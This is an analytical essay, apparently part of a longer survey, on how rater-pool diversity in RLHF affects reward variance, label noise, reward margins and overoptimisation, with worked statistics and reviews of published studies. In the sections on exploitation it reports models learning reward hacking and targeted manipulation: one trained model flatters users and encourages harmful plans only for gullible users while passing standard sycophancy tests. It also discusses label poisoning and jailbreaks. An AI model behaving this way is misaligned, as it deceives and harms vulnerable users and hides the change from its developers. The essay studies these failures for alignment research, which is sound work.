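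Reward variance is the spread of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a policy needs some reward variance to learn. If all the likely responses get nearly the same score, training changes the policy slowly. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1/(reward variance)^(1/3).

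They also tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, all rescaled to produce scores of similar size. One ranked every pair of responses correctly, but they had compressed its scores to a reward variance of only 0.11. The five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. The policy still improved faster with less accurate models than with the perfectly accurate one. This advantage shrinks with longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and may then fall.

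*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a related measure with a more confusing name, "preference variance", as the spread of predicted choice probabilities across pairs of a policy's own responses. It describes how strongly a model distinguishes between responses, so it can be high even if every rater agrees.

Disagreement among raters usually lowers reward variance. Suppose everyone in a like-minded pool chooses response A over B 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then puts A's reward 2.20 above B's. If half the pool chooses A 90% of the time and the other half only 30%, A wins 60% of comparisons and the gap falls to 0.41. For a policy that writes A and B equally often, the reward variance drops from 1.21 to 0.04. The argument that a broader pool raises variance therefore works only if disagreement raises estimation variance.

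### Whether a broader pool gives more variable labels

Premise 1 is plausible, but the effect may be small on everyday requests, where the five-country survey found about as much variety within each country as across them. A broader pool probably has a larger effect on religious or political questions.

A broader pool would also produce noisier labels if the new raters were less consistent, but their backgrounds don't imply that they would be. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistently they judged harmfulness. Recruiting from more groups should therefore add points of view without necessarily making the raters less consistent.

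Premise 2 depends on how evenly the original pool is split. If a randomly chosen rater picks A with probability p, a single label has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.09 when p is 90%, 0.24 when it is 60%, and highest at an even split. New raters make the labels more variable if they bring a one-sided vote closer to 50–50, but less variable if the original pool was evenly split and they mostly favour one side.

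### When dissimilar raters make the estimate less stable

Premise 3 is true when a few raters do most of the work. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a brief answer to a detailed one and can afford 1,000 labels. The average person in the population chooses the brief answer 60% of the time, and τ² is the variance of this rate between people. If J randomly recruited raters supply equal shares of N labels, the proportion of labels favouring brief answers has variance

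variance of the estimate = τ²/J + (0.6 × 0.4 − τ²)/N

The τ²/J term comes from which raters the developer happens to recruit, and the other term comes from how much each rater's choices vary from one label to the next.

In a population of similar people, half might choose the brief answer 50% of the time and half 70%, so τ² is 0.01. In a population of dissimilar people, the rates might be 30% and 90%, so τ² is 0.09.

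| Raters | Labels from each | Variance of the estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 similar | 100 | 0.00123 | 3.5 percentage points |
| 10 dissimilar | 100 | 0.00915 | 9.6 percentage points |
| 1,000 similar | 1 | 0.00024 | 1.5 percentage points |
| 1,000 dissimilar | 1 | 0.00024 | 1.5 percentage points |

About one time in six, seven or more of ten dissimilar raters would happen to come from the group that likes detail, and the developer would wrongly conclude that people prefer detailed answers. With ten similar raters, this would almost never happen.

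If 1,000 people give one label each, differences between them do not affect the variance, because each label has a 60% chance of favouring the brief answer whether everyone wavers a little or the population contains two opposed camps. A developer who replaces ten similar raters with 1,000 dissimilar ones therefore cuts the variance to about a fifth. Even 83 dissimilar raters with 12 labels each would match the variance from ten similar ones.

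The extra variance also comes entirely from which people happen to be recruited. If the developer went back to the same ten people for another 1,000 labels, the dissimilar raters would give the steadier estimate (a variance of about 0.00015, compared with 0.00023), because people with strong preferences answer more consistently. A developer who knew which camp each person belonged to could get this lower variance by recruiting five from each. In practice, quotas by age, sex or nationality would achieve only part of this reduction, because people in the same group still differ.

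The example with ten raters resembles some real projects. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 each. If 40 raters were as dissimilar as those in the example, the standard error could not fall below 4.7 percentage points, however many labels they supplied.

A large pool can have the same problem if the developer assigns prompts by language or subject. A project with thousands of raters may have only ten who judge answers to medical questions in Hindi, and the reward for those answers will depend on who the ten are.

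Spreading the labels across many people gives a steadier average but makes careless raters harder to identify. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated the reliability of individual raters and found that most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The raters with very low scores had mostly judged too few examples for a stable estimate. With one label per person, a developer cannot tell who is careless.

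### When disagreement shrinks the reward margin

Disagreement also changes the size of the margin that the labels are used to estimate. Suppose that 100 raters from the like-minded pool and 100 from the split pool in the reward-variance example each compare responses A and B once.

The Bradley–Terry margin is the log-odds of A winning, log(p/(1 − p)). Liu and colleagues give the formula for how much information a comparison contains about the reward, which for a single pair is p(1 − p). With N labels, the standard error of the margin is therefore

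standard error = 1 / √(N · p(1 − p))

| | Like-minded pool | Split pool |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 90% | 60% |
| Margin | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Standard error | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Margin divided by standard error | 6.6 | 2.0 |

The standard error is smaller in the split pool, even though its labels are more variable. Log-odds change more slowly near an even split, so a sampling error of 3 percentage points moves the margin by 0.13 if it turns 60% into 63%, but by 0.39 if it turns 90% into 93%. In this example, more disagreement lowers the variance of the reward estimate, the reverse of premise 3.

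But the margin shrinks much faster than the error. The like-minded pool's result is 6.6 standard errors from zero, so the developer can be practically certain which response its raters prefer. The split pool's result is only two standard errors from zero, and most labels would favour B in about 2% of samples, or 17% if each sample had only ten labels. Most pairs in InstructGPT received a single label, which would favour B 40% of the time in the split pool and 10% in the like-minded pool. A reward model also learns from similar pairs, so it does better than these figures, but close questions still need more data.

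The smaller margin is correct if the split pool matches the target population and the stated rule is to follow the pooled choices. In that case the population is also divided, so the reward should favour A only slightly.

### When the smaller margin matters

How the developer trains the policy determines whether the absolute error or its size relative to the margin matters. With a fixed KL coefficient β, the absolute error matters. The best policy multiplies the odds of A by e^(margin/β), so overestimating the margin by one standard error multiplies them by a further e^(standard error/β). If β is 0.5, that factor is 1.9 for the like-minded pool and 1.5 for the split pool, so the policy trained on the split pool's reward is less exposed to sampling error.

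The policy trained on the broader pool's reward also moves less from its starting point, an even chance of writing A or B. It reaches a KL divergence of 0.08, compared with 0.63 for the policy trained on the like-minded pool's reward. A fixed KL penalty coefficient therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point where raters disagree.

Many training methods remove this caution. Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly rescale rewards so that different reward models score on a similar scale. If a developer rescales the split pool's margin to 2.20, its standard error grows to 1.11, and an error of that size multiplies the odds by about 9 instead of 1.5. Lowering β until the policy reaches a set KL divergence has the same effect. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the scores, so shrinking all the margins equally does not restrain it.

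How the developer rescales rewards also matters. Suppose raters agree on coding questions but are split on religious ones. Dividing all rewards by the same number keeps the religious margins relatively small, so the policy still changes less on those questions. Some algorithms instead rescale each prompt separately. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, normally divides the rewards for a prompt's responses by their standard deviation, which enlarges small margins the most, along with the errors in them.

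The variance argument is therefore weak for training with a fixed coefficient and unscaled rewards. It is stronger for best-of-n sampling and for methods that do the same amount of optimisation regardless of how much the raters disagree.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated raters

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) separated rater disagreement from random noise in *AlpacaFarm* and measured how each affected overoptimisation. They were building a cheap simulator for research on human feedback, with language models in place of human raters, and wanted it to reproduce the overoptimisation they saw with real people.

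The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and collected comparisons of its responses to 10,000 instructions. They trained reward models on the comparisons, optimised the model against them and measured how often its responses beat those of OpenAI's older Davinci003. As optimisation continued, the win rate rose and then fell when the comparisons came from 16 crowdworkers, but it did not fall when they came from a single GPT-4 prompt.

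Dubois and colleagues suspected that human variability was part of the reason. They defined variance as the average error of one judgement against the majority of three others, and found it was 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt and 0.35 for the crowdworkers. This measure combines disagreement between raters with each rater's own inconsistency, so it could not show which of the two mattered.

To imitate both, they assembled 13 simulated raters, of which five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and in the examples they contained. One GPT-4 rater was instructed to favour long answers and another to favour short ones. This pool's variance was 0.26. The team then added noise by replacing half the labels with coin tosses. This reverses a quarter of the labels on average, and it raised the variance to 0.43.

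An ablation tested the two changes separately under best-of-n sampling:

| Simulated raters | No added noise | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | Win rate kept rising | Overoptimisation appeared |
| 13 raters | Win rate kept rising | Overoptimisation was strongest |

Using 13 raters produced no overoptimisation until Dubois and colleagues added noise, which had an effect even with one rater. They concluded that noise caused most of the overoptimisation. They also tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. Overoptimisation first appeared at 25%, and higher rates generally made it worse. The effect was strongest with 13 raters and noise together, so the variety of raters may have added to overoptimisation once noise was present.

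This is limited evidence against the idea that disagreement alone causes overoptimisation. All the raters were language models, now several generations old, and their judgements differed mainly because they used different underlying models. Such differences have little to do with the religious, cultural or political disagreements that a broader human pool would bring. The models' judgements also varied less than the crowdworkers' until the researchers added noise.

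A win rate that is still rising may also not have peaked yet. AlpacaFarm normally used at most 1,024 responses per prompt, while the gold-reward experiments went up to 60,000 and found overoptimisation even with noise-free labels from one source. Noise may make the peak come earlier, but removing it does not make a reward safe at every level of optimisation.

Another AlpacaFarm result does not fit the variance argument well. The team trained policies with reinforcement learning on three sources of comparisons, and crowdworkers judged the policies' outputs. The policy trained on the 13 noisy simulated raters won 43% of the time, about the same as the starting model's 44%. The policy trained on the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the one trained on the crowdworkers' own comparisons won 55%. The crowdworkers were far more variable than the GPT-4 prompt, yet their feedback produced the policy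 that people liked best. The benefit of using feedback from the people who would judge the outputs outweighed the harm from their variability.

### What random noise does to a reward model

Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If raters choose A with probability p and a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random, the new probability p′ satisfies

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flipping 25% of labels reduces a 90% preference to 70%, and flipping 30% reduces it to 66%. The majority preference stays the same for any flip rate below one half, so a reward model with enough data should still rank most pairs correctly.

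Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this on four public datasets and four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. They say performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped, but this slightly overstates the models' robustness, since one 7-billion-parameter model lost about a fifth of its accuracy at 30%. As noise increased, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% and the models became less overconfident. On one dataset, the average gap between predicted and actual choice rates fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

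These results are compatible with AlpacaFarm's because accuracy and resistance to optimisation are different properties. Accuracy is the share of ordinary pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, whatever the margin. Optimisation selects the highest-scoring of many responses, so smaller margins make it more likely that other errors determine which response is selected.

In the earlier example, a response's score was V + X, its true value plus an independent error, both with variance 1. The highest-scoring of 100 responses had an expected true value of 1.77. If noisy labels halve the part of the score that reflects true value and leave the error unchanged, that figure falls to 1.12. Noise can therefore make optimisation less effective, but optimisation lowers the true value only when there are errors of another kind, such as a reward for excessive length.

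More data can compensate for label noise. When 25% of labels are flipped, a developer needs about four times as many labels to detect a near-even preference as reliably as with clean labels, and about nine times as many for a 90–10 preference. AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy comparisons may therefore have contained no more information than 2,500 clean ones. The extra labels would improve the true reward only slowly, because the √min(log M, K) law has the same form when labels are noisy.

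*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. When examples with opposite preferences are easy to tell apart, the trained model's error rate stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to 50%. The gap between that point and 50% shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of comparisons. When the examples are harder to tell apart, the model needs far more data. The error rate counts wrongly ranked pairs, so, like Shen and colleagues' result, it doesn't measure the effects of heavy optimisation.

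All of this concerns random noise, which a developer can reduce by asking clearer questions or collecting repeated judgements. But if raters want different things, asking them again will produce the same split.

### Unstable learning from varied raters

The clearest report of training failure with varied raters is *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2024), a study of simulated robots trained to walk, run and handle objects. PEBBLE, a standard method, learned a reward from comparisons of short stretches of movement. It scored about 1,000 on a walking task with a perfect rater, but roughly half that with 100 varied raters. With varied raters, it also failed to learn a workable policy on a task with a four-legged robot.

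Despite the paper's title, these raters were computer programs. They all judged by the same true reward, so they had the same goal for the robot and differed only in how well they applied that reward. Each had its own level of randomness, its own degree of short-sightedness and a probability of up to 20% of reversing its answer. Some were also more likely to call two movements equal.

The main comparison also changed two things at once, replacing one perfect rater with 100 imperfect ones. Xue and colleagues partly separated the two changes by repeating a running task with one, 10 and 100 imperfect raters. With one imperfect rater, both PEBBLE and the team's improved method did worse than with a perfect rater, so imperfection was harmful even without variety. The improved method's advantage over PEBBLE grew with the number of raters. This suggests that varied errors cause problems for PEBBLE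 that the improved method handles better, but the size of the advantage does not show how much PEBBLE itself deteriorated.

The failure also differed from overoptimisation. Xue and colleagues attribute the failure to fluctuations in the learned reward that disrupted policy training. Their main remedy constrained the reward model's internal representation of each movement, which narrowed the range of its rewards. On the running task, strengthening this constraint in two steps raised the score from about 200 to 400 and then to nearly 600, with the same 100 raters. Much of the damage therefore depended on how the reward model handled inconsistent labels.

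### Evidence from real raters' split votes

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the argument on real disagreement, using datasets in which several raters judged each comparison. One reward model learned from the proportion of votes for each response, so a three-to-one vote counted as a 75% preference. Another learned only which response won the majority. As the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the model that learned from proportions had smaller margins.

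The team trained two 3-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with split votes from human raters, one using the majority vote and the other using the proportions of votes. They used each to optimise a 1-billion-parameter policy, with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. In best-of-n sampling, the majority-vote and proportion models did about equally well. In reinforcement learning, the gold score quickly deteriorated under the majority-vote model, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. The paper does not report this problem for the proportion model.

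Trouble came from the model that treated every majority as unanimous, not from the one that learned from disagreement, as we would expect from the variance argument. The majority-vote model counts a two-to-one vote the same as a three-to-zero vote, so it learns large margins on questions where the raters were divided. Yet it was more accurate than the other model on a standard benchmark, at 75.9% against 71.7%.

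Fang and colleagues also used extra quality labels from other AI models to build a model that estimates how much each response's value varies. Lowering the scores of responses with more variable values improved best-of-n selection. Developers can therefore use disagreement as a warning, but only if a majority vote hasn't hidden it.

Both reward models in the experiment learned from the same raters, so it compares ways of recording disagreement, not narrow and broad pools. The gold reward was itself a model and may share errors with the models it was used to evaluate. A direct test would need equal numbers of comparisons from a narrow and a broad pool of real people, on the same responses, with each rater supplying the same number of labels. Researchers would then optimise against the reward model trained on each pool and ask people from the target population to judge the results at several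 stages.

### The form of the argument that stands

A broader rater pool raises estimation variance when a few dissimilar raters supply most of the labels for one kind of question, but not in general. A developer can prevent the increase by spreading those labels across more people. When each person supplies only a few labels, a broad pool gives an estimate at least as stable as a narrow one.

The remaining claim is about the size of the margin. Disagreement among raters shrinks the reward for qualities they value differently more than it shrinks the reward for their shared biases. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, for example, preferred answers with lists 69% of the time. Suppose raters in every group have this preference but would reject it on reflection, and that it adds to their other preferences in the Bradley–Terry formula. If response B has a list and A does not, the like-minded pool's support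 for A falls from 90% to 80%, and A still wins easily. The split pool's support for A falls from 60% to 48%, so B now gets the higher reward.

Random noise weakens the raters' preference for lists along with their other preferences, whereas sincere disagreement about content leaves the preference for lists as a larger share of what the reward model learns. Best-of-n sampling, rescaled rewards or a fixed KL budget will then turn a small reward advantage for lists into many more lists. Adding more raters of the same kinds would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the 48% more precise.

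Recruiting only like-minded raters would restore the large margin by leaving out people who disagree. The reward would then understate disagreement in the target population, and the policy would move further towards answers that much of that population does not want.

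## The argument that a broader rater pool opens new gaps to exploit

Small reward margins make existing errors easier to exploit. Some researchers also argue that combining dissimilar raters' judgements creates errors that a like-minded pool would not produce. Two position papers make this claim directly, but neither supports it with an experiment or a proof.

### What the two papers offer

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should fit models to individual users instead of an average one. One reason Gârbacea gives is that "averaging over inconsistent signals creates spurious correlations/artifacts that models learn to exploit". That sentence has no citation, but nearby Gârbacea cites a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for the idea that uncertain reward models can be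 exploited, and the gold-reward study by Gao and colleagues for the fact that policies exploit reward errors. The gold-reward study took every label from one fixed model, so it cannot show that disagreement makes exploitation worse.

Gârbacea also writes that an averaged reward model cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. The Bradley–Terry model can, because unanimity produces a large margin and an even split produces none. However, it cannot distinguish raters with opposed preferences from raters who are indifferent.

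Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, propose an "alignment trilemma", in which no version of RLHF can have all three of these properties for a large population:

- **Representativeness.** The reward model's estimate of a policy's value is within ε of the average value that the population gives it.
- **Tractability.** The data and computation needed grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
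- **Robustness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's average value stays above a chosen minimum despite disturbances such as corrupted data, hostile inputs or a change in the kind of prompt.

The paper claims that a representative and tractable system must give up robustness, and it gives two ways this could happen. The reward model might rely on superficial features of each group's language, which would lead to safe but generic answers, or someone might corrupt about 5% of the labels. The paper offers no data or derivation for either. Its abstract claims to "prove" a lower bound on computation, but the paper states the bound without deriving it, and the limitations section describes the results as "complexity sketches" without empirical validation. The bound also concerns the computation needed to achieve representativeness and robustness together, not whether varied raters make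 a reward easier to exploit.

Their definition of representativeness even counts against the claim. When a policy exploits a reward, the reward model scores it far above the value people give it, so the policy fails the definition however varied the raters were. A system that meets the definition for a small ε therefore cannot have a badly exploited reward, at least until something disturbs the system.

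Neither paper settles the matter, so the claim depends on whether variety among raters could plausibly cause the harm. A broader pool creates a new gap only if a narrower pool, with the same number of comparisons, would have brought the reward closer to the target. Otherwise, the broader pool has only failed to close an existing gap. Four mechanisms could create new gaps, but only flattery tailored to the user has clear experimental support under optimisation, and that evidence comes from simulated users.

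### Opposed preferences in a single reward

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two people comparing cups of coffee at random temperatures, one who loves it iced and one who loves it hot. They pooled the choices without recording who made them and fitted a single model, which learned to serve lukewarm coffee that neither person likes.

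A simplified version shows why. Temperatures run from −10 to 10, the two favourites are at −2.5 and 2.5, and each person always chooses the cup closer to their favourite. Against a random alternative, iced coffee wins every time when its fan is judging and half the time when the other person is, which makes 75% overall. Lukewarm coffee, at 0, wins 75% of the time with each person. Every temperature between the two favourites also wins 75% overall, so they all have the same Borda count and therefore the same reward.

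If lukewarm coffee is worthless to both people and the target is average utility, this reward is wrong. A pool containing only the hot-coffee drinker would have led the model to please at least one of them, so the broader pool has created a new gap. But a flat reward does not train the policy to prefer lukewarm coffee. The policy's choice depends instead on the starting model's tendencies and on any other errors in the reward, such as a bias towards lists that the raters share.

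Dumoulin and colleagues found something similar with text. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then used both as synthetic raters. A third model, trained on sentences of all lengths under 50 tokens, supplied 32,768 pairs of sentences for comparison. For each pair, they picked one of the raters at random.

The table shows how often each rater preferred the shorter sentence, with the average of the two in the last column.

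| Comparison | Rater who likes short sentences | Rater who likes long sentences | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short over medium | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| Medium over long | 98% | 16% | 57% |
| Short over long | 100% | 5% | 53% |

After tuning on these choices, the third model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater did. When the choices came from a single synthetic rater that favoured both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both kinds and avoid medium-length ones.

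The pooled choices slightly favour short sentences over medium ones, so the model probably did not learn that medium length was best. More likely, the raters' preferences largely cancelled out and left the model closer to its original behaviour. The experiment shows that a single model can fit two opposed raters badly, but it does not show overoptimisation, because the team did not increase the optimisation in stages and check whether the raters' satisfaction eventually fell.

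Siththaranjan and colleagues provide better evidence of exploitation. They used a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful responses were and others had judged how well the responses avoided assisting with harmful requests. A standard reward model trained on the combined data gave each response a single score, which hid any conflict between the two aims. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, work by setting these aims against each other. The researchers also trained a model that estimated a range of possible scores for each response. When responses with a wide range were marked down, this model preferred the jailbroken answer much less often.

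Averaging conflicting judgements can therefore hide an exploitable weakness. Here, however, the conflict came from two sets of instructions and could have arisen among raters with identical backgrounds. Users also exploited the weakness through their prompts, whereas overoptimisation arises during training.

### Thin data for each group

With a fixed budget, adding groups means collecting fewer comparisons from each. Suppose a developer can afford 200 comparisons of two kinds of answer. Each group prefers one kind 60–40, but the groups differ in which one. The Bradley–Terry margin for each group is then 0.41 in one direction or the other.

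The last column is for a hypothetical policy that picks the highest-scoring of 16 equally good kinds of answer. The errors in their scores are independent, normally distributed and of the size shown.

| Groups | Comparisons per group | Standard error of each group's margin | Chance that most labels favour the less popular answer | Expected overstatement for the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.25 |
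| 4 | 50 | 0.29 | 6% | 0.51 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.65 | 17% | 1.14 |

With 20 groups, the expected overstatement is nearly three times the margin the developer is trying to measure.

A single reward for everyone avoids this problem because it uses all 200 comparisons to estimate the pooled preference. The data become sparse when the reward has to differ between groups, either because the developer personalises it or because the groups write different prompts, as in the earlier example of medical questions in Hindi.

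Even then, spending the whole budget on one group and applying its preferences to everyone may be worse. For a group with the opposite preference, the margin will be wrong by about 0.81, more than the typical error of 0.65 from ten of that group's own comparisons. Splitting the budget therefore narrows an existing gap for people who disagree with the original pool, but opens a new one for the original group, whose standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.65. A developer can avoid this trade-off by expanding the budget along with the number of groups.

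Gârbacea cites research in which models predicted the majority's preferences well but systematically mispredicted those of minority raters. This supports the premise that rewards can be less accurate for small groups. The further claim that optimisation exploits those inaccuracies rests on the general point that a learned reward is unreliable where labels are few. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* both make that point, but neither compares large and small groups.

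### Telling each group what it likes

If a prompt reveals which group the user belongs to, a policy can earn a high reward by giving each group the answer it likes to hear. Suppose two equal-sized groups disagree about a political question. Raters prefer an answer endorsing their own side to a balanced answer 80% of the time, but prefer an answer endorsing the other side to the balanced one only 5% of the time. On reflection, everyone would want the balanced answer.

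When the prompt gives no clue to the user's views, an answer that endorses one side beats the balanced answer in only 42.5% of comparisons. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the KL coefficient β is 0.5, optimisation makes the balanced answer 1.8 times as likely as the partisan one. Each group's ratings limit the effect of the other group's bias. With raters from only one group, optimisation would have made that side's answer 16 times as likely as the balanced one for every user.

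But if the prompt reveals the user's side and raters from that side judge the responses, flattery wins 80% of comparisons. The policy then becomes 16 times as likely to flatter each user as to give a balanced answer. Replacing the one-sided pool with a more varied one has extended the flattery to the second group.

The result depends on who rates which prompts. If the developer assigns raters at random, about half of each prompt's raters will disagree with the user, and the balanced answer wins again. Random assignment is impossible when users rate their own conversations, and it is a poor choice when a prompt needs a rater who speaks a particular language. Developers could still use random assignment for political questions in a language both groups speak.

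Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce this kind of tailoring. They repeatedly trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked political questions whose wording hinted at their views. The model already tended to agree with users before training, and afterwards it agreed more strongly, even when their views were extreme.

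In another setting, users told the model about harmful things they wanted to do, such as stealing or abusing drugs. Some users, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded the model for encouraging them, while others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their plans while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The trained models often scored little worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer could easily miss the change.

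This experiment shows that good feedback from 98% of users does not protect the other 2%. A broader source of feedback could also create a gap, since a model trained only on the ratings of the 98% would not have been rewarded for treating the rest differently. But the users were language models playing roles, and gullibility is not a demographic category. The method trained directly on users' ratings without a separate reward model, so the fault was labelling error. Williams and colleagues did not test whether a varied pool of independent raters would produce the same behaviour.

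### Careless and hostile labels

Recruiting more people may bring in some who answer carelessly and a few who want to steer the model. Careless answers mostly act like the random noise that AlpacaFarm tested, but hostile raters can push the reward in a direction they choose.

The 5% figure from Sahoo and colleagues is less alarming when the bad labels are spread evenly. If 5% of labels always favour response B, they reverse the majority only when fewer than 52.6% of the other labels favour A. Bad labels do more damage if they are concentrated on questions that few people have judged.

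A larger pool can also limit the harm a few raters can do. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had each supplied an equal share of the labels, two of them would have supplied about 5%. In a pool of 3,600 equally active raters, it would take 180 to supply that share. Developers can screen a varied pool as carefully as a narrow one.

A varied rater pool makes hostile raters harder to screen out. Answers that would stand out in a like-minded pool, because everyone else disagrees with them, may look like a sincere minority view in a varied one. A developer who removes people for disagreeing will therefore lose some of the raters they set out to recruit. Questions with known answers can catch careless raters without penalising sincere disagreement, but a hostile rater can answer them correctly.

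Even well-meaning raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this happens because of how a reward model combines preferences. In the earlier example, 60% of raters ranked three responses A, B, C and the other 40% ranked them B, C, A, which gave B the highest reward. If the 60% falsely rank B last, their first choice, A, gets the highest reward instead. Just over a third of them would be enough to change the result.

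Raters who all want the same thing gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, so disagreement creates this incentive. To act on it, raters would need to know roughly what the others prefer and care about the resulting model. The mathematical result doesn't show whether paid raters meet either condition.

### Raters who share the same working conditions

Shared working conditions, mentioned earlier as a possible source of correlated errors, could also push a demographically varied pool in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk) develops this idea for raters who are tired or distressed, for example after reading about violence or self-harm. It suggests that people under sustained strain may prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. Unlike a stable cultural preference, this preference might change after the rater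 has rested.

Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the more validating response by δ. The share of all labels favouring that response rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53–47. This adds 0.12 to the reward margin, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the validating response's probability relative to the other's by about 3.3.

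If strain affects every group of raters equally, adding more varied raters or more labels would not remove the error it causes. Testing the reward model on more choices by the same raters would not reveal it either, because those choices would contain the same bias.

A more varied rater pool does not close this gap, and the gap's size is unknown. The numbers are illustrative, and most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. A planned pilot study will check whether the measures can detect the expected style in models' responses, but it will not test whether raters' working conditions caused that style.

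Recruiting new raters could widen the gap if a developer found them through contractors whose raters work longer hours or get less support. The working conditions would then be the cause, and the developer could improve them without narrowing the pool. A developer with timestamps and rater identities could also check whether raters' choices drift over a shift or change after they handle distressing material.

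## Remedies and the problem each one addresses

Once developers know which error in a reward is largest, they can choose a remedy that reduces it. Most remedies reduce one of the three errors defined earlier (representation bias, labelling error and fitting error), and several make another one worse.

### Changing whose preferences count

The most direct remedy for representation bias is to recruit raters in proportion to the target population. If recruitment falls short, the developer can reweight the comparisons, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. In the example of replies to a bereaved user, secular raters made up 90% of the pool but only 25% of the target population. Their comparisons get a weight of 0.25/0.9, or 0.28, and the religious raters' comparisons get 0.75/0.1, or 7.5. The weighted share choosing the secular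 reply then falls from 75% to the population's true 42.5%.

This correction makes the estimate noisier because 100 comparisons by religious raters now carry three-quarters of the total weight. By a standard approximation, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, the effective number of comparisons falls from 1,000 to about 176. Reweighting therefore reduces representation bias but increases fitting error. It also does nothing for a group with no members in the pool, such as the blind users in the earlier example.

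Neither sampling nor reweighting changes the rule that combines people's choices, which for a standard reward model is roughly the Borda count. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) tested how stable that rule's results are on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much people valued each answer, then held those estimates fixed while varying how often each answer would appear in comparisons. This changed the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the winning answer on 136.

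### Protecting the worst-served group

A group-wise worst-case objective replaces the pooled reward with a separate reward for each group and trains the policy to raise whichever is lowest. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one. However, identifying the lowest reward requires absolute levels, and comparisons provide only differences in reward.

In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant makes each well-off student 1 unit worse off and each low-income student 20 units better off. If both groups are at 0 when the chatbot omits the grant, mentioning it puts the well-off students at −1, so the worst-case rule favours omission. If the well-off students instead start at 30, omission leaves the low-income students at 0, while mentioning the grant puts them at 20 and the well-off students at 29, so the rule favours mentioning it. The students would make the same choices in both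 cases.

Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak assumptions, only rules that take a weighted average of the groups' rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. This excludes the worst-case rule. A developer can still use that rule after fixing a zero point, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the starting model. But the rule then protects the group that gains least, which may not be the group that is worst off.

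### Learning separate rewards

Averaging separate rewards avoids the zero-point problem, because adding a constant to one group's rewards does not change which response has the highest average. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type of user, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons before training the policy. *PEBS* (June 2026) adjusts rewards to individual raters. A developer can also skip averaging and serve each user according to their group's reward.

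Separate rewards can capture how strongly people care only within limits. Someone who gains 10 units from an answer and someone who gains 20 will both choose it in practically every comparison, so a few thousand choices are not enough to distinguish them. A group that answers more consistently will also appear to care more, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a reward from how consistent the choices are.

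Training several reward models costs more and leaves little data for each group. It also makes tailored flattery easier if the policy can infer which group a user belongs to.

### Limiting optimisation

Limiting KL divergence or stopping training early reduces the damage from all three errors, because a policy that moves less exploits each error less, though it also gives up some of the improvement. A developer can set the KL limit according to how many comparisons are available, but a broader pool of annotators does not make a large limit safe.

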